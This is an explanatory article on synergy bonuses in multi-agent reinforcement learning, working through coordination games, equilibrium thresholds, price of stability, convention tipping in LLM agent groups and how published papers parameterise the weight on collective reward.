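# Synergy bonuses in multi-agent reward design: paying agents for pursuing the same goal as their partners

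## What is a synergy bonus?

A synergy bonus is extra reward that an artificial agent receives when its partners pursue the same goal as it does. The idea comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in one environment. Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, has closely related ideas. Designers can use the bonus when agents have their own preferences and would otherwise pursue different goals. Agents receive it on top of the reward for satisfying those preferences, so the designer must also decide how much weight to give each.

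*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines problems of cooperation as cases in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. It distinguishes situations of pure common interest from mixed-motive ones, where interests partly agree and partly conflict, and where trust, deception and commitment become problems. A bonus for agreement matters most in mixed-motive settings, because agents with identical interests have no private preference for it to outweigh. But even agents that agree on the best outcome can fail to reach it, as in the stag hunt below.

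### Agents, rewards and equilibria

In this field, an agent is a program that chooses actions to collect reward. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes the learning loop. The agent observes the state of its environment and acts. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. A learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function is the rule that calculates the reward from what happened, and a poor one can slow learning or produce unintended behaviour.

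In this setting, each goal has its own reward function. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that turns on the oven. The action should earn a reward if the robot's task is to cook and a penalty if its task is to leave the house safe for a weekend away. In the simple games used here, each agent picks one goal from a short list and does nothing else.

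With several agents, each one's reward depends on what all of them do. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. The best policy against an opponent that always plays rock is to always play paper, but the opponent is learning too, and paper may no longer be best once it changes its play. The reward function also determines whether the agents have any reason to help each other. In a foraging task from the same paper, two agents gather resources and lose a little reward at every time step. If both receive reward for every resource that either one collects, their best plan is to divide the resources and finish quickly. If each receives reward only for the resources it collects itself, an agent may do better by first taking the resource nearest to the other agent, even though the task then takes longer.

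To predict where such agents end up, researchers mostly look for Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, explain that if every agent learns independently, treating the others as part of its environment, and the learning settles on deterministic strategies, then those strategies form a Nash equilibrium. However, learning may never settle. A game may also have several equilibria, some with low payoffs for every agent, and nothing in the definition favours the good ones.

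### The formula

Suppose each agent $i$ picks a goal $g_i$. With a synergy bonus, its reward is

$$r_i = v_i(g_i) + \sigma \times n_i$$

Here $v_i(g_i)$ is the goal's personal value, or what it is worth to agent $i$ regardless of what its partners do. $n_i$ is the number of partners that picked the same goal, and $\sigma$ (sigma) is the bonus per matching partner. If an agent's goal has a personal value of 2, the bonus is 0.5, and two of its three partners share the goal, the agent receives 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.

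Game theorists studied this formula without considering learning agents. In *Efficient Equilibria in Polymatrix Coordination Games*, Rahn and Schäfer (2015) place players on a network. Each player's payoff is the sum of an individual preference for its own choice and a payment from each link to a neighbour. Their examples include coworkers choosing which project to work on and friends choosing a mobile phone provider. In the general version, the payment can vary with the link and with the pair of choices. Setting it to $\sigma$ when two neighbours make the same choice, and to zero otherwise, gives the synergy bonus. *Coordination Games on Graphs* (2015) covers the case without individual preferences, in which a player's payoff is the number of neighbours that chose the same colour.

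In Rahn and Schäfer's games, both agents on a link receive the payment, which guarantees that a Nash equilibrium exists. Let $\Phi$ be the sum of all personal values, plus $\sigma$ for every pair of partners with the same goal. When one agent switches goals, its reward and $\Phi$ change by the same amount: the change in its personal value, plus $\sigma$ for each match gained, minus $\sigma$ for each match lost. So every switch that benefits the agent making it also raises $\Phi$. Because there are only finitely many combinations of goals, these switches must eventually stop, at a Nash equilibrium.

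This guarantee does not hold for one-way bonuses. *Coordination Games on Directed Graphs* (Apt, Simon and Wojtczak, 2016) describes a ring of players, each paid only for matching the player before it. Suppose three players start with A, B and B. The second switches to A to match the first, and then the first switches to B to match the third. This gives B, A, B, which is the starting pattern moved along by one place, so the switching can go on forever. This ring has equilibria, such as everyone choosing A, but the paper shows that some other one-way networks have none in which every player makes a definite choice.

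### Two running examples

In the two-goal game, agent 1 values goal A at 3 and goal B at 1, while agent 2 values A at 1 and B at 3. The table gives agent 1's reward first and agent 2's second, with the bonus included.

| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks A | 3 + σ, 1 + σ | 3, 3 |
| Agent 1 picks B | 1, 1 | 1 + σ, 3 + σ |

Without a bonus (σ = 0), the agents have no reason to coordinate. Agent 1 gets 3 from A and 1 from B whatever its partner does, so it picks A. Agent 2 picks B for the same reason. Each gets 3, and this pair of choices is the only Nash equilibrium.

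A large enough bonus for matching turns the game into the "Battle of the Sexes", a standard example in economics. *On Discrete Preferences and Coordination*, by Chierichetti, Kleinberg and Oren, retells the story behind the name, in which a couple want to go to a movie together but one wants to see movie A and the other movie B. The game then has two equilibria, both agents on A and both on B, and each agent prefers a different one. At A, agent 1 gets 3 + σ and agent 2 gets 1 + σ. They cannot compromise, because no movie lies halfway between the two. The bonus needed depends on the value gap, which is the 2 points of personal value that an agent gives up by leaving its favourite goal for its partner's.

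The other example is the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Hunters must all stay at their posts to catch a deer, but a hare runs past within reach of one of them. The payoffs used here come from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001).

| | Hunter 2 hunts stag | Hunter 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1 hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunter 1 hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has two Nash equilibria. If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3, and if both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0. Both hunters prefer the first equilibrium, but hunting stag is riskier. As Skyrms points out, a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either will choose hare, because it is worth 3 for certain while stag is worth 2 on average.

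In the formula, hare has a personal value of 3 and stag has a personal value of 0, because a lone stag hunter catches nothing. The payoff of 4 for hunting stag together comes from the environment. If a designer added a synergy bonus σ, two stag hunters would each get 4 + σ. Two hare hunters would also get the bonus, for 3 + σ each, because the basic formula rewards agents for sharing any goal.

### Synergy in the world and synergy in the reward

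The 4 in the stag hunt and the σ in the formula have very different roles, though they are easy to confuse because both are numbers in a reward table.

A real synergy exists when the environment lets agents do something together that none of them can do alone, regardless of the reward function. Nisioti and colleagues mention lifting a heavy box, and they illustrate synergy with doors that open only when each lock meets the key of its own colour. An agent can carry at most one key, so opening a door takes two agents. Skyrms borrows an older example from David Hume, in which two men are in a boat that moves forward only if both row.

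A designed synergy bonus exists only in the code that grants it, so it can raise the agents' rewards without making them better off. In the two-goal game, the goals are worth 3 + 3 = 6 to the agents when they pursue separate goals, and 3 + 1 = 4 when both pursue A. If the designer sets σ = 3, each agent receives 3 more for matching, and their rewards on A add up to 6 + 4 = 10. The training curves then show a total well above the 6 they earned apart, even though the goals are worth 2 less to them. Only a real synergy is a benefit in itself. A designed bonus is justified if it leads the agents to a real synergy, or if it stands in for a benefit that their personal values leave out, such as the convenience to a user of having two assistants work on the same job.

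This is a special case of an old problem in reward design. Wolpert and Tumer, in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, start from a "world utility" that rates how the whole system behaves, and ask which reward functions for the individual agents will make that utility high. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly distinguishes the designer's true preferences from the proxy reward that the agent optimises, which only approximates them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a reward function only as evidence of what the designer wants, to be interpreted in light of the training scenarios the designer had in mind. A synergy bonus fits that description well. A designer who chose σ with heavy boxes in mind probably didn't consider a room full of light ones, where the same bonus would keep the agents together when they should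 spread out.

Some work contains both kinds of synergy. *Intrinsic Motivation for Encouraging Synergistic Behavior* (Chitnis, Tulsiani and colleagues, 2020) studies tasks that agents can only complete together, which is real synergy. Success is rare at first, so the agents get little to learn from. The paper therefore adds a training reward for joint actions whose effects differ from the predicted combination of each agent's separate effects. This reward is a designed bonus, but a joint effect on the world triggers it, whereas a shared goal triggers the bonus in the formula above.

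*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses one symbol for both a payoff that comes from the task and a bonus that the designer sets. Its simplified model of language models working on a hard question has a threshold for "collaborative synergy". Once the agents have made enough collaborative moves, each receives a reward of 1, which represents the task payoff of a nearly guaranteed correct answer. The analysis then implies that agents trained together will collaborate if this reward is high enough. The researchers take that as a reason to raise it in training, which makes it a designer's bonus as well.

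### Three ways to reward the same agents

The chief alternatives to a synergy bonus are to leave the agents with their personal rewards or to have them share rewards. In one line each:

- Purely personal reward: an agent receives only what its own goal brings it.
- Synergy bonus: an agent receives its personal reward plus σ for each partner that pursues the same goal.
- Reward sharing: an agent receives part of what its partners earn, whatever goals they pursue.

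Reward sharing may be the most common cooperative design. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman, 2021) describes extra reward based on other agents' well-being as a prevalent approach. In the pursuit experiments in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), for example, a pursuer under individual reward earns something only when it catches the prey itself, while under mutual reward every pursuer receives the sum of the team's rewards. When the agents in the two-goal game go to different goals, reward sharing still rewards each agent for the other's 3, while a synergy bonus gives them nothing extra.

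### Other names for the idea

"Synergy bonus" is a descriptive label, and searching the literature for it will miss most of the relevant work. Rahn and Schäfer write about coordination games "with individual preferences", and Chierichetti and colleagues about "discrete preference games". Apt and colleagues do use the word "bonus", but for what a player gets for choosing a colour regardless of its neighbours. The reward for matching a neighbour is a weight on the link between them. Their formula is the same as the one given above, but "bonus" names the other term. Nisioti and colleagues use "goal alignment" for a measurement, the percentage of training episodes in which two agents pursue the same cooperative goal.

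Related work blends each agent's preferences with a reward for a common task. Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to a musical ensemble whose members have their own tastes but must together please an audience. They call the weight on the shared part the "mixing factor", α. Chierichetti and colleagues instead use α for the weight on the personal part, so an α of 0.9 means a nearly selfless agent in Durugkar et al. and a player that leans heavily toward its own preference in Chierichetti et al.

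## How large must the bonus be to change an agent's goal?

In the two-goal game, the bonus must exceed the value gap of 2 to change an agent's goal. If agent 2 is on B, agent 1 gets 3 by staying on A and 1 + σ by joining its partner on B, so joining is better only if σ > 2. If agent 2 is on A, agent 1 gets 3 + σ from A and 1 from B, so it stays on A, its favourite, whatever the bonus. The calculation for agent 2 is the same with A and B swapped.

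If the bonus is below 2, each agent therefore has one best choice whatever its partner does, and the only equilibrium has the agents on separate goals. Even a bonus of 1.9 leaves their choices unchanged. Above 2, the separate pair is no longer an equilibrium, because either agent would gain by joining the other. Both agents on A and both on B become equilibria instead. At exactly 2, an agent is indifferent between joining the other and staying separate, and all three outcomes are equilibria.

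The bonus gives the agents a reason to pursue the same goal, but it doesn't determine which goal. When σ = 3 and each agent is pursuing its own favourite, the first to switch gets 1 + 3 = 4 and the other gets 3 + 3 = 6, so each would rather wait for the other to switch. If both switch at the same moment, they end up pursuing each other's favourites and get 1 each.

When the agents' value gaps differ, a bonus can leave only one equilibrium. Suppose agent 1 valued B at 2 instead of 1, so that its gap was only 1. Any bonus between 1 and 2 would then move agent 1 to B without moving agent 2, and both on B would be the only equilibrium. A bonus above 2 would bring back the second equilibrium. A designer who knows the gaps can therefore choose a bonus between them to make the agent with the smaller gap adopt the other's goal.

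### The group's threshold is lower

Including the bonus, the agents collect 6 in total when apart and 4 + 2σ when together, so matching gives the higher total when σ exceeds 1. But the agents still stay apart when σ is between 1 and 2. At σ = 1.5, for example, they would collect 7 together instead of 6 apart. The agent that switches would give up 2 and gain only 1.5. Its partner would also gain 1.5, but that gain isn't part of the switching agent's reward, so it doesn't affect the decision.

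Whether it is a problem for the agents to keep different goals depends on whether the bonus reflects a real benefit. If each agent really gains 1.5 when their goals match, keeping different goals lowers their combined total by 1, and the designer has a reason to raise the bonus to just over 2. If the bonus is only a training device, the agents are better off with different goals, with a real total of 6 instead of 4, and a bonus above 2 would do harm.

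Where a top-up is worth making, only one agent needs it. *Approximate Equilibrium and Incentivizing Social Coordination* (Anshelevich and Sekar, 2014) studies games with the same reward formula. It measures how far an outcome is from being stable as the largest factor by which any player could raise its reward by switching alone. At σ = 1.5 with both agents on A, agent 2 gets 2.5 and could get 3 by switching, a factor of 1.2. Paying agent 2 a little over 0.5 to stay on A is enough to keep both agents there, at about half the cost of raising the bonus for both. The paper shows that for any game of this kind, a designer can either compute a nearly stable outcome with a high total reward or keep a near-optimal outcome in place with small payments.

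### Doubt about the partner

So far each agent has known what its partner will do. Suppose instead that agent 1 thinks agent 2 will pick B with probability $p$. Then A is worth 3 + σ(1 − p) on average and B is worth 1 + σp, so B is better only if

$$p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

A bonus σ just above 2 changes agent 1's goal only if the agent is almost certain of its partner's goal. At σ = 3 it has to be more than 83% sure, and at σ = 10 more than 60% sure.

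In the stag hunt, an agent may choose hare because it doubts that its partner will hunt stag. If the partner hunts stag with probability $p$, hunting stag is worth $4p$ on average and hunting hare is worth 3, so stag is better only if $p$ is above 3/4. A bonus of 2 for hunting stag together raises the value of stag to $6p$ and lowers the required probability to 1/2. If the designer gives the same bonus for any match, the value of hare also rises, to $3 + 2(1 - p)$, and stag is better only if $p$ is above 5/8.

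| Bonus σ | Needed p, bonus for joint stag only | Needed p, bonus for any match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

The general expressions are 3/(4 + σ) for the first kind of bonus and (3 + σ)/(4 + 2σ) for the second. The second falls toward 1/2 as the bonus grows but never reaches it, so an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare will still hunt hare, however large the bonus for matching in general.

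Game theorists call hare the risk-dominant equilibrium for this reason. Skyrms describes a population whose members adapt to one another but occasionally make random mistakes. These mistakes sometimes move the population from hare to stag and sometimes from stag to hare, but when they are rare, the population hunts hare almost all the time. A bonus for any match leaves hare risk-dominant, so it should not change this result. A bonus above 2 for joint stag makes stag risk-dominant, so the population should then mostly hunt stag.

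These probabilities assume agents that care only about their average payoff. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) trained agents with different degrees of risk aversion on a stag hunt in which hunting stag together gave a reward of 4, hunting hare gave 2 and hunting stag alone gave 0. The least risk-averse agents settled on stag, with team returns near 60, and the most risk-averse settled on hare, with returns near 20. When the researchers perturbed the partner's behaviour, the stag hunters' returns dropped sharply, while the hare hunters' barely changed. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) likewise finds in theory that as agents become more risk-seeking, the long-run outcome shifts from the equilibrium with the best worst case to the one with the highest payoff.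 So a designer can't work out how large a bonus to set from the payoff table alone.

### Larger groups

With many partners, an agent compares two sums. Staying on its favourite brings the favourite's personal value plus σ for each partner there. Leaving brings a personal value lower by Δ, plus σ for each partner on the other goal. It therefore switches when

$$n_{\text{other}} - n_{\text{own}} > \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}$$

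With Δ = 2 and σ = 0.5, the surplus must exceed 4. If the agent has ten partners and there are two goals, at least eight must be on the other goal. With three goals, fewer can be enough, because partners on the third goal don't count toward the surplus. For example, six partners on B, one on A and three on C give B a surplus of 5 over A.

Under this rule, changing one agent's preference can turn a stable split into full agreement. Suppose there are eleven agents, so that each has ten partners, and each starts on the goal it prefers. If seven prefer A and four prefer B, a B agent has seven partners on A and three on B. The surplus is exactly 4, so it has no reason to switch, and the split is stable. If eight prefer A and three prefer B, a B agent has eight partners on A and two on B. It switches, which increases the surplus for the remaining B agents, and soon all eleven are on A.

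In the seven-to-four split, even the four agents on B would gain if they all moved to A. Each gets 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 on B and would get 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 on A. But the first to move would initially get 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5, the same as before.

It also matters whether the designer bases the bonus on the number of matching partners or on the fraction that match. With ten partners, a bonus of 0.5 per match equals a bonus of 5 times the matching fraction, but the two differ for other group sizes. The table shows how many partners must be pursuing the other goal before an agent with Δ = 2 switches to it.

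| Number of partners | 0.5 per matching partner | 5 × matching fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | never switches | 3 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 100 | 53 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 503 | 701 |

A bonus per partner grows with the group. With four partners it is too small to change any agent's goal, but with a thousand it can reach 500, so a personal value of 3 hardly matters and an agent follows almost any majority. If the bonus instead depends on the fraction of partners who share the agent's goal, the majority needed to change that goal stays at just over 70% in every group. A designer who doesn't know how many agents will run together should probably prefer this version.

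Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2024), in *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions*, simulate a fraction-type bonus in a harder setting. Each of 256 agents repeatedly chooses between two options and learns from its past rewards. Every pair of agents has a random tie, which may reward them for making the same choice or different ones. No simple pattern of choices satisfies all the ties. Even when every tie rewards both agents equally, agents in large groups learn to earn an average reward of about 1.40, compared with a best possible average of about 1.53.

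The researchers then add an incentive, J₀, multiplied by the group's average choice. When ties are equal, theory for large groups predicts no effect up to J₀ = 1. Above 1, the agents begin to lean the same way, although some still choose against the majority because their own ties reward them for it. Far above 1, they all make the same choice. The value 1 is also the typical size of an agent's reward from its ties when the others choose at random, so the incentive starts to work when it is as large as that reward.

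At the threshold, the bonus is only 1/256 per pair, while a typical tie is worth 1/16, sixteen times as much. The bonus works because it pushes every pair in the same direction, while the random ties largely cancel out. The simulations set the agents' own preferences for either option to zero, so they don't test the value gap directly. Garnier-Brun and colleagues expect small preferences to change little and large ones to make agents follow their own preference.

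### How good is the best equilibrium?

The two-goal game at σ = 1.5 had one equilibrium, and it was worse than matching. Chierichetti and colleagues work out how bad this can get on any network. They count costs instead of rewards: an agent pays for being away from its favourite and for each neighbour on a different goal. With the collective weight $w$ on the second part, agent $i$'s cost is

$$c_i = (1-w)\, d(s_i, g_i) + w \sum_{j \in N(i)} d(g_i, g_j)$$

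Here $s_i$ is the agent's favourite goal, $g_i$ is the goal it picks and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. The distance $d$ between two goals is 0 if they are the same and, in the simplest case, 1 if they differ. The switching rule above still applies, with (1 − w)/w in place of Δ/σ. For Δ = 2 and σ = 0.5, setting the two ratios equal gives w = 0.2.

Game theorists call a quantity like Φ, which tracks every agent's gain from switching, an exact potential function. In costs it is

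$$\phi = (1-w) \sum_i d(s_i, g_i) + w \sum_{\text{pairs}} d(g_i, g_j)$$

where the second sum runs over pairs of neighbours. When agent $i$ switches, each term that changes appears once in $\phi$ and once in $c_i$, with the same weight, so the two change equally. Any choice of goals that minimises $\phi$ is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

The total cost $C$ counts every mismatch twice, since both neighbours pay for it, while $\phi$ counts it once. So $\phi$ is never more than $C$, and $C$ is never more than $2\phi$. Let $x$ minimise $\phi$ and let $y$ minimise the total cost. Then

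$$C(x) \le 2\phi(x) \le 2\phi(y) \le 2C(y)$$

There is always an equilibrium whose cost is at most twice the optimum, so the price of stability (the ratio of the best equilibrium's cost to the optimal cost) is at most 2.

The two-goal game comes as close to that limit as any game can. In its original units, the agents lose 2σ in missed bonuses if they stay apart and 2 in personal value if they match. The ratio is 3 to 2 at σ = 1.5 and approaches 4 to 2 as σ approaches 2 from below. Once σ passes 2, matching becomes an equilibrium and the ratio drops to 1.

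Chierichetti and colleagues show that with two goals, every network has an optimal equilibrium if and only if w is at least 1/2 or exactly 1/3, which means the bonus σ must be at least Δ or exactly Δ/2. The exception at Δ/2 arises because partners come in whole numbers. An agent switches when the surplus of partners on the other goal exceeds Δ/σ, but the group benefits when the surplus exceeds half of that, because each new match helps two agents. An agent can therefore stay put when switching would help the group only if a whole number lies between these two thresholds. For σ = Δ/2, the thresholds are 1 and 2, with no whole number between them. For Δ = 2 and σ = 0.5, they are 2 and 4, so an agent facing a surplus of 3 stays put even though the group would do better if it switched.

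As a result, the worst case doesn't improve steadily as the bonus grows. With Δ = 2, the worst price of stability is close to 2 when σ is just under 1, drops to 1 at σ = 1, then rises to 1.5 at σ = 1.5 and close to 2 again when σ is just under 2.

With more goals, the guarantee for w ≥ 1/2 holds if the distances between them are path lengths in a tree. The simplest case is a line, such as positions along a political spectrum. For other sets of goals, the price of stability can come arbitrarily close to 2 even at w = 1/2.

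Agents that switch goals one at a time also reach an equilibrium fairly quickly, though it may not be the best one. *On Finding Pure Nash Equilibria of Discrete Preference Games* (Ishizuka and Kamiyama, 2022) shows that the number of switches grows at most with the square of the number of agents when the weight is fixed and there are three or more goals, all equally different from one another.

### Stuck on a goal that nobody prefers

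The worst equilibrium can be much worse than the best. Suppose all eleven agents value A at 3 and B at 1, but all are pursuing B, perhaps because an earlier task favoured it. With σ = 0.5, each gets 1 + 5 = 6. An agent that switches to A alone gets only 3, so none will switch, even though each would get 8 if they all pursued A.

Chierichetti and colleagues compare this to an industry that has converged on a technical standard no firm individually wants. The price of anarchy, which is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the optimal cost, has no upper limit in their games because the cost is zero when everyone is on A. Even a small bonus per partner can create the trap, because the combined bonus from all partners only has to exceed the value gap. A bonus of 0.5 per partner is enough for any group of six or more.

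Agents can also get stuck pursuing different goals. In an example from Anshelevich and Sekar, each firm gets 1 for locating at its own favourite site and 1 more for every other firm at the same site. If ten firms are each at their own favourite site, all different, their total is 10. A firm that moves to another's site loses 1 and gains 1, so no firm gains by moving. If all ten were at one of those sites, their total would be 91.

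Moving together would solve both problems. If eight of the eleven agents on B left for A at once, each would get 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 instead of 6, and the other three would follow. But a large bonus can block even a coordinated move. If one agent preferred B and σ were raised to 3, the ten who prefer A would each get 1 + 30 = 31 on B. If all ten left without the eleventh, each would get 3 + 27 = 30. Each would gain 2 by moving to its preferred goal but lose 3 by having one fewer partner, so one agent's refusal to move would be enough to keep the other ten on B.

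How serious the loss seems depends on whether the bonuses are counted. With bonuses included, the group gets 343 on B and could get 361 on A, a difference of about 5%. The goals themselves are worth 13 to the agents on B and 31 on A, a difference of about 58%. The loss looks small in the first comparison because both totals include a bonus of 330.

This explains an apparent conflict between two theoretical results. Rahn and Schäfer count rewards, including bonuses, and find that the best total can be any multiple of the worst equilibrium's total if agents only move alone, but at most twice that total if no group of any size can gain by moving together. Chierichetti and colleagues count costs, and find that the worst outcome stable against groups can still cost about n times the optimum, where n is the number of agents. The holdout example fits both results. The second result is more relevant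 to a designer whose bonus doesn't reflect any real value.

### Getting a group unstuck

Rahn and Schäfer prove that no rule for dividing the payment on each link unequally between the two neighbours limits the price of anarchy in general. Fixing some agents' choices works better. For any target outcome, a designer can choose k of the n agents and hold them to their part in it, and any equilibrium the rest reach will have at least k/n of the target's total reward. In practice a few agents may be enough. If two of the ten scattered firms go to the same site, a third gets 2 by joining them and 1 by staying, and the rest follow.

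Rahn and Schäfer add that the designer can later release the fixed agents, because the total reward can only rise from there. This is true when agents have no preferences of their own, since Φ is then exactly half the total. When agents do have preferences, the total can fall, as in the two-goal game at σ = 1.5. If the designer holds agent 2 on A, agent 1 stays there too, and the total is 7. Once released, agent 2 goes back to B, and the total falls to 6. Temporary control changes the outcome permanently only if the new outcome is an equilibrium without that control.

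Skyrms describes a gentler version, in which one central hunter plays with everyone and changes its choice much less often than the others do. If that hunter happens to switch to stag, the rest will probably follow within two rounds. The population then spends about half its time hunting stag, instead of almost none.

Experiments with language models have measured how many fixed agents it takes to overturn a group's convention. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) let groups of 24 agents settle on a shared name for something, then added a minority that always used another name. The smallest tested minority that overturned the convention in at least half the runs was 20% for two models, 30% for two and 40% for three. For two more models, even 40% was not enough. In a comparable experiment with people, the figure was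 between 21% and 25%.

These shares are below the half that the switching rule would require if agents had no preference between the names. Short memory may explain part of the difference. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings, and when a quarter of the group is committed, committed partners are the majority in about one in ten runs of five meetings. For most of its models, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) defines the critical minority as the smallest that flips the group within 30 rounds, so a longer limit could give a lower share.

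Language models can also settle as a group on an option they disfavour individually. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, rewarded pairs of agents equally for matching on either of two words. Single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to converge on "gay". The agents lost nothing by this reversal, because their preference was only a leaning in the first choice and had no reward attached. Still, the result shows that a group's choice can't be inferred from its members' preferences.

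In the experiments with people reported in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021), a threshold model correctly predicted whether a norm would change in 96% of the experimental societies. Participants weighed the benefit of leaving the norm against the cost of not conforming, while their preferences slowly shifted away from it. When they could set that cost themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted.

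## Why does the trade-off need an extra parameter?

The personal values in the two-goal game set the value gap at 2. Neither those values nor the number of matching partners determines how many points a match should be worth, so the designer has to choose that number.

One number is enough, because the overall size of a reward makes no difference to an agent that always picks the best option. An agent that gets 3 from A and 4 from B picks B, and it would do the same if the rewards were 300 and 400. Suppose a designer gives the personal term a weight of $a$ and the collective term a weight of $b$, both positive:

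$$r = a \times \text{personal} + b \times \text{collective}$$

Dividing by $a$ gives the personal term a weight of 1 and the collective term a weight of $b/a$, which is the form with σ. Dividing by $a + b$ gives them weights of $1 - w$ and $w$, with $w = b/(a+b)$. The agent makes the same choices under all three forms, so only the ratio of $b$ to $a$ matters.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, prove a version of this for agents that receive their own payoff plus a multiple of the group's total. If some multiple makes the outcome with the highest total an equilibrium, the same multiple still works when every payoff is multiplied by the same positive number.

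Their multiple has no units because both terms are payoffs and scale together, whereas a synergy bonus has units. If a designer doubles the personal values in the two-goal game to 6 and 2, the gap becomes 4 but the number of matching partners stays the same, so a bonus of 3 is now too small to change any agent's goal. A designer could easily cause this by accident, for instance by rescaling the task rewards to help training.

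The problem is worse when the personal rewards have no natural scale. Durugkar and colleagues use a learning algorithm to infer each agent's personal reward from examples of the behaviour it prefers. Many rewards of different sizes would explain the same behaviour, so two agents with the same weight on the shared task may be making different trade-offs.

### Converting between σ and w

If each match adds 1 to the collective term, the two forms are related by

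$$\sigma = \frac{w}{1-w}, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma}{1+\sigma}$$

The two-goal game's threshold of σ > 2 becomes w > 2/3. A condition that Durugkar and colleagues derive for shared tasks gives the same answer. An outcome with the highest shared reward is an equilibrium if every agent's weight satisfies

$$w > \frac{\text{personal gain from leaving}}{\text{personal gain from leaving} + \text{shared reward lost}}$$

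If both agents are on B, agent 1 would gain 2 by leaving but lose a bonus of 1 for matching its partner, so w must be above 2/(2 + 1) for it to stay.

The figure of 2/3 depends on the units. Chierichetti and colleagues use a penalty of 1 instead of 2 for being away from one's favourite, so the same threshold becomes w > 1/2. This difference in units is also why a bonus of 0.5 corresponds to w = 0.2 in their units but to w = 1/3 here. If each match added 10 to the collective term, the threshold would be 1/6. A reported weight of 0.4 therefore means little unless the paper also gives the typical size of both terms.

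Equal steps in w change the bonus σ by unequal amounts. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the bonus from 1 to about 1.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the bonus from 9 to 19. At w = 1 the personal term disappears, which no finite bonus can achieve.

### How papers write the weight

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) let each agent keep a share s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the other agents. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) instead give each agent its own reward plus the others' average reward multiplied by an "altruism level" λ, which is negative for an agent that gains from harming others.

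Another convention, borrowed from social psychology, uses an angle to represent how an agent weighs its own reward against that of others, with 0° for a selfish agent and 90° for one that cares only about the others. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) uses the angle as a target for the split of reward and subtracts a penalty when the actual split differs from it.

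| Name of the number | The agent's reward | Collective weight w |
|---|---|---|
| Added bonus, σ | personal + σ × matches | σ/(1 + σ) |
| Mixing factor, α (Durugkar and colleagues) | (1 − α) × personal + α × shared | α |
| Weight on own preference, α (Chierichetti and colleagues, in costs) | α × personal + (1 − α) × mismatches | 1 − α |
| Share of reward kept, s (Willis and colleagues) | s × own + (1 − s) × others' average | 1 − s |
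| Altruism level, λ (Villin and Dimitrakakis) | own + λ × others' average | λ/(1 + λ) if λ ≥ 0 |
| Added multiple of the total, α (Apt and Schäfer) | own + α × group total | α/(1 + α) |
| Angle as a pair of weights, θ | cos θ × own + sin θ × others' average | sin θ/(sin θ + cos θ) |
| Angle as a target, θ (McKee and colleagues) | own − penalty for missing the target split | none |

The last row has no conversion because McKee and colleagues need two numbers, the target angle and the strength of the penalty. The angle also depends only on how the rewards are split, not on their size, so the penalty is the same whether everyone in the group earns 1 or everyone earns 100.

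Willis and colleagues, like Chierichetti and colleagues, apply the weight to the agent's own payoff, so s = 0.9 describes a nearly selfish agent and corresponds to w = 0.1.

The meaning of the weight also depends on whether the collective term includes the agent's own reward. Apt and Schäfer convert between four published forms that differ in this way. For example, if one of two agents counts its partner's reward half as much as its own, four different weights can describe the same behaviour. The weight is 1 if the agent adds a multiple of the group total to its own reward. If it instead takes a weighted average of its own reward and a collective term, the weight is 2/3 when that term is the group's average reward, 1/2 when it is the group total and 1/3 when it is the partner's reward alone.

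The table converts only the numerical weights. An agent that puts a weight of 1/3 on its partner's reward can still choose differently from one that puts a weight of 1/3 on matching its partner's goal, because the collective terms are different.

### A simulation with a goal-alignment parameter

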